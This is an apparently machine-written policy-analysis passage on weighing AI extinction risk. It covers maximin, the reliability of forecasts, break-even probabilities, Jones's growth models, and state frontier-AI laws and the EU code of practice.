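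The objection is weaker against maxmin expected utility because that rule still uses probabilities. If a halt has at most a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100, its worst expected loss is 11 and it remains the best choice. If that maximum chance is above 2%, restricting is better than halting, and if it is above 10%, even proceeding is better than halting. The policymaker therefore needs estimates of the danger from a halt as well as the danger from AI. The 20% and 0.12% describe only the danger from AI, so a policymaker who relied on them alone would be assuming that a halt carries no risk.

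On climate change, Rendall replies that scientists have a well-supported explanation of why high emissions are more dangerous than low ones, while the idea that emissions cuts would lead to nuclear war is far-fetched. This reply is weaker for AI, because the sceptics in the 2023 study doubted the explanation of how advanced AI would cause extinction, and the harm from losing a medical breakthrough or falling behind a reckless rival is not far-fetched.

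The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, asks when regulators should use maximin despite such problems. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions, which are that no reliable probabilities exist, the chooser cares little about the gains that caution gives up, and the alternatives have outcomes that are hard to accept. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy, added that the threat must be realistic.

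Advanced AI may meet maximin's conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but a general halt fails its condition about gains. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice large improvements in income, health and safety. He wants regulators to consider the best cases too, since a new technology may produce what he calls miracles. Cheap measures come much closer to meeting the condition about gains, but critics object that maximin is then trivial, because removing a possible catastrophe at almost no cost needs no special rule to justify it.

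Past uses of the rule are also a reason to apply it cautiously. Gardiner thought it suited genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. He also warns that a society that spent heavily to eliminate every potential catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for serious harms that are 90% likely.

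Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as one such case. He reaches this conclusion by comparing what caution would prevent with what it would cost, and he accepts that some societies will take too many precautions.

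## Whether AI risk estimates are fit for policy

Apart from maximin, the decision rules in the previous section all use forecasters' probabilities in some form. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not use these probabilities at all. In their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies. But a government has to justify its actions to the public, and they argue that nobody can justify any particular estimate of extinction risk.

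### No past cases and no theory

A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, known as a reference class. Car insurers use the accident records of similar drivers, and a different set of records might change their estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk that AI will cause human extinction, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to predict the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

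Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, has defended using reference classes even for events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, for example, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations, treaty withdrawals or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard events like a Greek exit as far less unusual than extinction by AI.

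A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed a very large asteroid impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls as energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to destroy world agriculture. Like Weitzman, they extend a curve beyond the data, but physics gives them better grounds for its shape and for the point at which harm becomes catastrophic. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level systems need by assuming they need as much as the human brain. That assumption is much weaker than the physics behind the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of such systems.

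The remaining basis for risk estimates is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. They conclude that forecasters' hunches about extinction are no more credible than anyone else's. But people can judge well without a formal model, so this conclusion would not follow if the forecasters had a good enough track record. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also argue that no track record could establish skill at forecasting extinction.

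### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Their example has two forecasters, F and G, who answer yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero.

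G never gives a probability below a floor of ε = 0.01, so it can exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but this barely lowers its logarithmic score. If the event does not happen, F scores almost exactly zero and G scores ln 0.99, or about −0.01. Only a share ε of the questions have probabilities below the floor, and G's score is lower by an amount of order ε on each, so F's average advantage is of order ε², or 0.0001.

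Luck affects the scores far more than F's advantage does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). For F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, N must be of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, F's advantage is only of order ε³, so N must be of order 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These large numbers depend on the assumption that F and G answer different questions, so much of the gap between their scores comes from which questions each one got. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%. Roughly 140,000 questions are then enough under the logarithmic score, and only about 1,400 of them affect the comparison. Simpler tests also exist. For example, if a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none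 happens, the forecaster has probably exaggerated, because that result would occur only 5% of the time if the true chance were 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the case when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. But nobody can assemble hundreds of independent events that resemble extinction by AI, and skill at forecasting other things may not carry over to forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the problem to deciding whether to believe an accurate election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year.

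They also give reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure does best by reporting the mean of the probabilities they have in mind, which can be well above the median. But a planner who maximizes expected welfare needs that mean, so this incentive does not distort the estimate for policy.

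### Justifying restrictions to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political principle that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, the people and companies that benefit from them would suffer a definite loss, and the government would have to justify it by a speculative risk that many of them doubt. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and they examined why risk estimates might be too high much more closely than why they might be too low.

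*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that there is no clear way to include limits on freedom in a cost-benefit calculation. Requiring a licence to build certain models limits freedom, while paying for defences against the same danger does not. The paper's example is California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority.

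People who fear AI can appeal to the same principle. They too will suffer the consequences if a company builds a dangerous system, and the belief that the system is safe is also controversial. However, a ban uses state coercion in a way that inaction does not. How much that difference should count is a question of political philosophy that better forecasts would not answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help on balance even if the existential risk is negligible, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research into how criminals actually use AI. They call the general approach resilience, which means making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the harm that occurs. In a May 2026 essay, introduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they set out the drawbacks of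 extraordinary intervention and argue that improving ordinary policymaking would also help with future technologies.

Disaster officials already think in a similar way. Juliette Kayyem, a former Homeland Security official, said at a June 2026 panel that success can mean 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Measuring success by deaths avoided suits most of the harm AI might do. It is less useful for extinction, which leaves nobody to recover, so any protection has to work before the damage becomes total.

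### Low confidence does not mean low risk

If the estimates are unreliable, the true risk could be far higher or far lower than they suggest. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor state that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay objected that such deep uncertainty should rule out this confident claim too.

Their 2025 essay gives two reasons for it. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on the same model and share its weaknesses, and fewer outside researchers will have the access they need to study safety. Both reasons are plausible, but they do not show that a restriction would add more danger than it removes. The same essay acknowledges that it is uncertain whether each policy, including inaction, would help or harm.

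A government that weighs expected gains and losses and decides not to restrict AI is also relying on a probability, even if it never states one. In the previous section's example, restricting AI lowers welfare by 2 units and halves the risk of losing 100, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 4%. Such a government is therefore acting as if the risk were below 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government may lack a legitimate reason to restrict anyone. That answer works for bans and licences, but it does not help an official divide a research budget between AI safety and vaccines, where neither choice limits anyone's freedom.

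Verbal descriptions of the risk can be even vaguer than numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a blunt verbal warning to figures that give a false impression of precision, and they note that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. But Tetlock told the Harvard Kennedy School panel that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, which lets experts avoid being proved wrong.

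The reader who commented on the 2024 essay accepted that policies should help if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they should also help if it is high. Incident reporting is useful whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, but at 20% it would be far too little on its own. A government that adopts only measures everyone can accept protects itself against wasting money, but it may be badly unprepared if the risk is high.

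Some of the measures in *AI as Normal Technology* fail the reader's test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models and more competition might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they still recommend pursuing both cautiously while preparing to change course. This makes sense if superintelligence is unlikely or if governments will see it coming, so their advice also depends on a judgement about probability. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their premises, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. If those claims are wrong, governments will have less time to change course.

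Given this uncertainty, *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should start building the capacity to oversee AI now, because this takes years and they cannot wait until the most powerful systems exist. The argument does not depend on an estimate of extinction risk, but it does assume a "real possibility" that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a probability expressed in words.

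### What a forecast assumes about safety work

Even a reliable forecast could mislead policymakers if they did not know what precautions it assumed. Another reader of the 2024 essay illustrated this with asteroids. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of extinction is lower than the chance of a collision course. Cancelling the deflection programme because extinction is unlikely would be a mistake, since the programme is part of the reason it is unlikely.

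The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk of catastrophe is 6% without a certain safety law and 1% with it. One thinks the law has a 90% chance of passing and reports an overall risk of 1.5%. The other thinks it has a 10% chance and reports 5.5%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of almost four, although they agree about what the law would achieve. A legislator who read only the 1.5% forecast might vote against the law because the danger seemed small, and if the law failed as a result, the risk would be 6%.

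Policymakers need to know the difference in risk between two policies they might actually choose. The LEAP forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress show that experts can answer conditional questions, and the panel's organisers could ask about specific laws in the same way, though the answers would still be personal judgements. This comparison doesn't require a baseline without safety work. The reader thought the lack of that baseline made probabilities useless for AI policy. Climate modellers can describe a world without any effort to cut emissions, but AI companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want that, so it is hard to say what AI without safety work would look like.

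### Pindyck's own use of expert judgement

In 2013, Pindyck criticised climate-economy models much as Narayanan and Kapoor criticise AI forecasts, calling the models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He argued that modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate arbitrarily, although these have huge effects on the results, and that their assumptions about climate damage have no basis in theory or data. He added that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he considered the most important influence on how much governments should charge for carbon emissions.

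Some economists replied that modellers could represent their ignorance by assigning probability distributions to uncertain inputs. Pindyck rejected this remedy in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (working paper 2015, final version 2017). He preferred a simpler, more transparent approach that focuses on the likelihood and impact of a catastrophe (quoted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*).

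That approach still requires probabilities, which Pindyck wanted to get from experts. According to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, he proposed that experts choose a few catastrophic scenarios, judge how severe each would be and estimate how emissions affect its likelihood. He calculated a carbon price by dividing the present value of the expected loss by the emissions cut needed to avert it. If cutting 200 billion tonnes would avert an expected loss with a present value of $20 trillion, the carbon price would be $100 per tonne.

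When Pindyck ran such a survey, many experts gave at least a 20% chance that climate change would reduce GDP by 20% or more in 50 years, according to a passage quoted by MasterResource, an advocacy blog. In his 2019 results, the average value of avoiding a tonne of emissions was $200 or more, but it fell to between $80 and $100 when he removed extreme answers and kept only experts who were confident in their judgements.

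Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to subjective probabilities applies to this survey too, and the result depended heavily on whose answers Pindyck counted. But his method lets readers see the guesses, which a complicated model may hide. Climate experts can also draw on physics and past temperatures, and Pindyck asked them how large an emissions cut would prevent the harm. AI experts have no comparable unit for measuring prevention.

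Howard and Sylvan (2016) proposed a compromise in which economists keep the models but calibrate them with expert judgement. In 2013, Pindyck advised starting with a low carbon tax and raising or lowering it as knowledge improved. Discussing that advice, Conversable Economist (2013) warns that because many unlikely chains of events could end in catastrophe, campaigners can always find one to support the policy they want. A transparent survey does not prevent this if its organisers ask about only one kind of disaster.

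### How the forecasters have done so far

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions against actual outcomes. Four of the 38 concerned AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and whether it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

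| Probability given to what happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models, so the evidence is much weaker.

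Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusted the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. The scores give little support for this preference. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts could beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. Forecasters also overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

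Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Narayanan co-authored the 2025 LEAP paper, for which Murphy and colleagues asked the panel to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The last row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with Dan Mayland, who also co-authored the LEAP paper.

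| Chance that AI solves or helps solve a problem | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of experts | 3–20% | 10–50% | 30–81% |
| Dan Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

Experts with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years, and several thought that language models could recombine known ideas but not produce the new ones these problems required. Metaculus forecasters were also cautious. As late as June 2026, their median date for an AI to solve one of the problems without human help was December 2035 in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability...* (2024), although only 17 people had answered and the question required a peer-reviewed proof.

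AI solved two of the problems before the end of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Two organisations that work on computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). OpenAI also solved half of a third problem, on Yang–Mills theory.

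The official scores may still make the pessimists look right about 2027. LEAP's question requires a report from the Clay Institute, which considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* records that by late November the institute had described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled but had awarded no prize. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because he had noticed the two-year rule. If the rule is applied, the 2027 question will resolve to no, and the experts' 10% will count as too high. The answer for 2030 is also uncertain, since the institute took about seven years to accept the one earlier solution.

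Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that questions about AI milestones can fail to measure the achievement that matters. They agreed with a forecast that gave AI a 96% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in three subjects. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 has a similar problem, since it is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

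### From errors about capability to estimates of risk

The mathematical results came earlier than most forecasters expected, as had the four results from the 2022 tournament. An event given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so its happening doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong. But forecasters who gave a low estimate of AI risk because they expected slow progress now have a reason to raise it.

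The LEAP panel's median probability of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, which shows roughly how much expectations about progress affect risk estimates. Someone who moves 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should add about 1.6 points to the panel's unconditional 5%. Even certainty about rapid progress would only double that estimate. By comparison, the two groups in the 2023 study gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 170, although they already agreed about how capable AI would become.

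The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so short-term accuracy does not show which group to believe about extinction either.

Policymakers can still use the record to examine the reasons behind an estimate. For example, a forecaster who gave AI a low chance of causing catastrophe because language models could not produce original ideas should reconsider after the 2026 proof about prime numbers. The proof is almost irrelevant if the forecaster's reason was that an AI system would struggle to reach every remote community.

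## Break-even probabilities and existing AI rules

Policymakers who cannot agree on the probability of catastrophe can still ask how high it would have to be for a particular policy to be worth its cost. That figure is the policy's break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost / (loss × fraction of the risk removed).

Policymakers can use the formula without forecasting the probability of catastrophe. They then only have to judge whether that probability is above or below the break-even value, and people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 may agree about that.

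### A cheap measure and an expensive one

The two illustrations below use Jones's figures for the United States of about $85,000 in GDP per person and $10 million for the value of a life. Extinction is then a loss of $10 million per person, not counting future generations. The probability in each is the chance of extinction within ten years if the government does not adopt the measure.

Suppose a cheap measure costs 0.1% of one year's GDP, or $85 per person, and removes 1% of the risk. Its break-even probability is

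85 / (10,000,000 × 0.01) = 0.085%, or about 0.09%.

An expensive measure costs 10% of GDP a year for ten years, or $85,000 per person in total, and removes half of the risk. Its break-even probability is

85,000 / (10,000,000 × 0.5) = 1.7%.

The table compares both with the ten-year forecasts given earlier.

| Risk of extinction over about ten years | Cheap measure worthwhile? | Expensive measure worthwhile? |
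|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, 0.009% | No | No |
| Sceptics in the 2023 study, up to 0.015% | No | No |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 0.35% | Yes | No |
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress, 0.08–0.8% | Yes, except at the very bottom of the range | No |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 0.2–2.2% | Yes | Only near the top of the range |
| People concerned about AI in the 2023 study, up to 2.8% | Yes | Yes, if most of the risk is extinction |
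| Evan Hubinger, more than 10% | Yes | Yes |

The tournament's experts and superforecasters would disagree about the cheap measure, but both would reject the expensive one. Hubinger's estimate is more than three times the concerned group's, yet the gap need not change either decision. The choice of pooling rule doesn't matter here, because both earlier averages across the concerned group and the sceptics, 1.4% and 0.2%, favour the cheap measure and rule out the expensive one.

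Tail shape also matters only for some policies. If a policy against a climate sensitivity above 10 °C had a break-even probability of 0.09%, it would pass under the Pareto and exponential curves compared earlier but fail under the normal curve. If its break-even probability were 1.7%, it would fail under all three.

Wrongly rejecting the cheap measure is also a much more expensive mistake than wrongly adopting it. Adopting it wastes $85 per person if the risk is zero, while rejecting it gives up a benefit worth $2,800 per person if the risk is 2.8%.

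The break-even probability is only as reliable as the estimate of how much risk the policy removes. If the cheap measure removes 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, its break-even rises to 0.85%, above every estimate in the table except those that assume rapid progress or come from people worried about AI. If it removes 10%, the break-even falls to 0.0085%, and even the superforecasters' median is high enough to justify the measure.

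An expensive programme can also pass the test even if most of its spending would fail on its own. Suppose the first $8,500 per person removes 30% of the risk, and the other $76,500 removes another 20% of the original risk. The first part breaks even at a risk of 0.28% and the rest at 3.8%. At a risk of 2%, the whole programme is worth more than it costs, but society would do better to buy only the first part.

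### The cost of doing without AI

A pause or a ban gives up everything that AI would have provided. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version 2024), Jones asked how large a risk of extinction those benefits could justify. As in his later spending model, he adds a constant to CRRA utility, and here he sets it so that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption.

In the simpler of the paper's two models, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a risk δ of extinction. If v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, society should continue as long as

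δ × v ≤ 10%.

Since v is 6 today, society should not start unless the risk is below about 1.7% a year, whatever its aversion to risk. Once it starts, people become richer and v rises, because they have more to lose. At a risk of 1% a year, society should stop when v reaches 10.

Risk aversion, η, determines how soon that happens. With η = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and v rises very slowly, so society stops only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is 33%. With η = 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. With η = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. Jones made up the annual risk for illustration. If it were 2%, society would never start.

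The second model has a single gamble. AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth permanently from 2% to 10% a year. With η = 2, Jones's welfare formula reduces to

W = 7/(1% + m) − 1/(1% + m + g),

where m is the annual death rate, g is the growth rate and 1% is the rate at which society discounts the future, net of births. Without AI, m is 1% and g is 2%, so W is 350 − 25 = 325. With successful AI, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, which means a risk below 4.9%.

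AI might also lengthen lives. If it halves the death rate to 0.5%, W rises to 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Longer lives account for most of that 29%, since halving the death rate with no extra growth would by itself make a risk of 26% acceptable.

| Highest acceptable one-time risk of extinction | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
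|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| η = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| η = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

In his 2025 talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones rounded these findings to 33% with log utility, 2% or less with η = 2 or 3, and 25% if AI also halves mortality. The 33% is the total risk from the simpler model. In the single gamble, "2% or less" is correct only for η = 3.

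The columns for infinite consumption show the reverse of Weitzman's dismal theorem, in which an unlimited loss outweighs every cost. With η at 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so a chance of infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing. With η above 1, utility has a maximum, and people who are already well off gain little from becoming infinitely rich. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way, which is why longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much.

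Values and expected benefits can therefore matter as much as the probability. Raising η from about 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of seven, and when η is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk by a factor of six. In the 2022 tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk differed by a similar factor. Two people who both put the risk at 10% can reach opposite conclusions if only one of them expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease.

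Disputes about the probability of extinction can also become irrelevant to the decision if AI's benefits are large enough. When extinction is the only danger, η is 2 and AI brings only faster growth, the limit is 4.9%. The two groups in the 2023 study put the probability at 20% and 0.12%, so they should disagree about whether to develop AI. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29% and both groups should favour going ahead.

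The acceptable risk also depends on income. With η = 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to the US average. In the simpler model, a person with half the average consumption should accept an annual risk of up to 4% to start using AI, while someone with twice the average should accept only up to 0.8%. Any single limit therefore favours some people's interests over others'.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption with η = 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not affect mortality, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI halved the death rate. Longer lives mean more people alive at any time, and the model counts their welfare in full. In Jones's simplest example, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, so a planner who adds up all welfare and does not discount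 the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction. Someone who sees no benefit in a larger population as such would accept a much lower risk.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a more cautious conclusion from a similar model. If utility has an upper limit and the risk of extinction cannot fall to zero, the model's planner would often prefer never to develop AI that can do all human work.

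Jones's limits compare developing AI now with never developing it, so a risk below the limit may still be worth reducing by waiting. With η = 2 and a halved death rate, the limit is 29%, so developing AI now at a 10% risk is better than never developing it. But in the same model, waiting a year would be better still if it lowered the risk to about 9.5%. Jones notes that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk.

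### What existing rules count as catastrophic

Legislators have mostly avoided the question of how likely extinction is. Three American states have passed similar laws for the largest AI developers, and all three define catastrophe as harm far less severe than extinction.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. They are the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

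- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and adds that a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the definition in the enacted version closely follows those of the other two states. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises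 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The amount of computing roughly indicates what a model can do, but it does not directly measure the probability or size of harm. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definition every year from 2027.

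| Rule | Harm that counts | Wording on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York (as amended) and Illinois | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York, original 2025 bill | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk"; harm must be a "probable consequence" |
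| EU code of practice | No figure in its rules for accepting risk; each developer sets its own levels | Developers estimate probability in words or numbers |

No law in the table sets a minimum probability, and the definitions don't mention tail shape. The original New York bill came closest to a cost-benefit test. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the cost of avoiding it, as a break-even probability does. The legislature later replaced the ban with duties to publish and report.

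Current laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do if it does. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. From 2028, Illinois requires an annual independent audit of whether the company has done what the law and its framework require. The audit does not check whether the remaining risk is low.

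The laws' low threshold is practical because a legislator can regard harm on that scale as foreseeable without taking sides on extinction. Forecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters than about extinction. In the LEAP survey, the medians for an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage differed by at most a factor of two. The laws cover only certain kinds of incident, but their damage threshold is a hundredth of the survey's.

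The drawback is that the definition puts an accident with 51 deaths in the same category as the death of everyone, even though California's legislature wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

Yet the larger disasters may provide most of the economic case for these laws. Suppose a disclosure law costs developers a total of $100 million a year and removes 1% of the risk. If each disaster causes $1 billion in damage, the law breaks even only if ten would otherwise happen every year. For $100 billion disasters, the break-even probability is 10% a year. For human extinction, counting only 340 million American lives, it is about 0.0003% a year. The superforecasters' median of 0.009% over a decade, or about 0.0009% a year, is three times that, so on these assumptions every group in the earlier table should support the law. The cost and the 1%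 are invented, but they show how people who disagree about the probability can still agree that a cheap rule is worthwhile.

### The European code and company frameworks

The European Union asks developers to estimate probability. Its code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

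A developer that signs the safety chapter must first identify the serious risks from its model and write scenarios for each. It then estimates the probability and severity of harm, the two quantities that Pindyck thought should determine policy. It can express these estimates as a probability distribution, as ranges of percentages and euros, or in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

The decision to release a model depends on levels of risk that the developer defines by what a model can do. At least one level must be one the current model has not reached. Estimates of risk may supplement these capability levels but cannot replace them. The developer must explain why its levels keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests, future improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. It may go ahead with the release only if it judges the risk acceptable.

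The code therefore requires developers to justify a limit but does not set one. If two companies estimated the same probability of the same harm, one could release its model while the other withheld its own.

The measures on estimating and accepting risk do not mention fat or thin tails. A full probability distribution would show the tail, but a developer that answers "unlikely" and "high" reveals almost nothing about it. For example, a category for damage above €1 billion would include both a €2 billion cyberattack and human extinction. The code's preamble gives the precautionary principle an important role where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. This is close to Weitzman's concern, although the preamble does not specify how much precaution a given degree of ignorance requires.

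Companies already had their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the code's requirement for clear and measurable limits on acceptable risk. The frameworks' definitions of serious harm can differ greatly from those in the law. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that killed 500 people could be catastrophic under California law but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

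### Limits stated in numbers

Some researchers want more explicit limits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. It suggests sorting AI systems into tiers by the harm they are expected to cause, with specific precautions for each tier. Everyone would then know in advance when stricter precautions apply.

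Suppose a regulator allowed each developer to cause at most 100 expected deaths a year. A developer could then run no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, or a 1 in 83 million chance of killing everyone.

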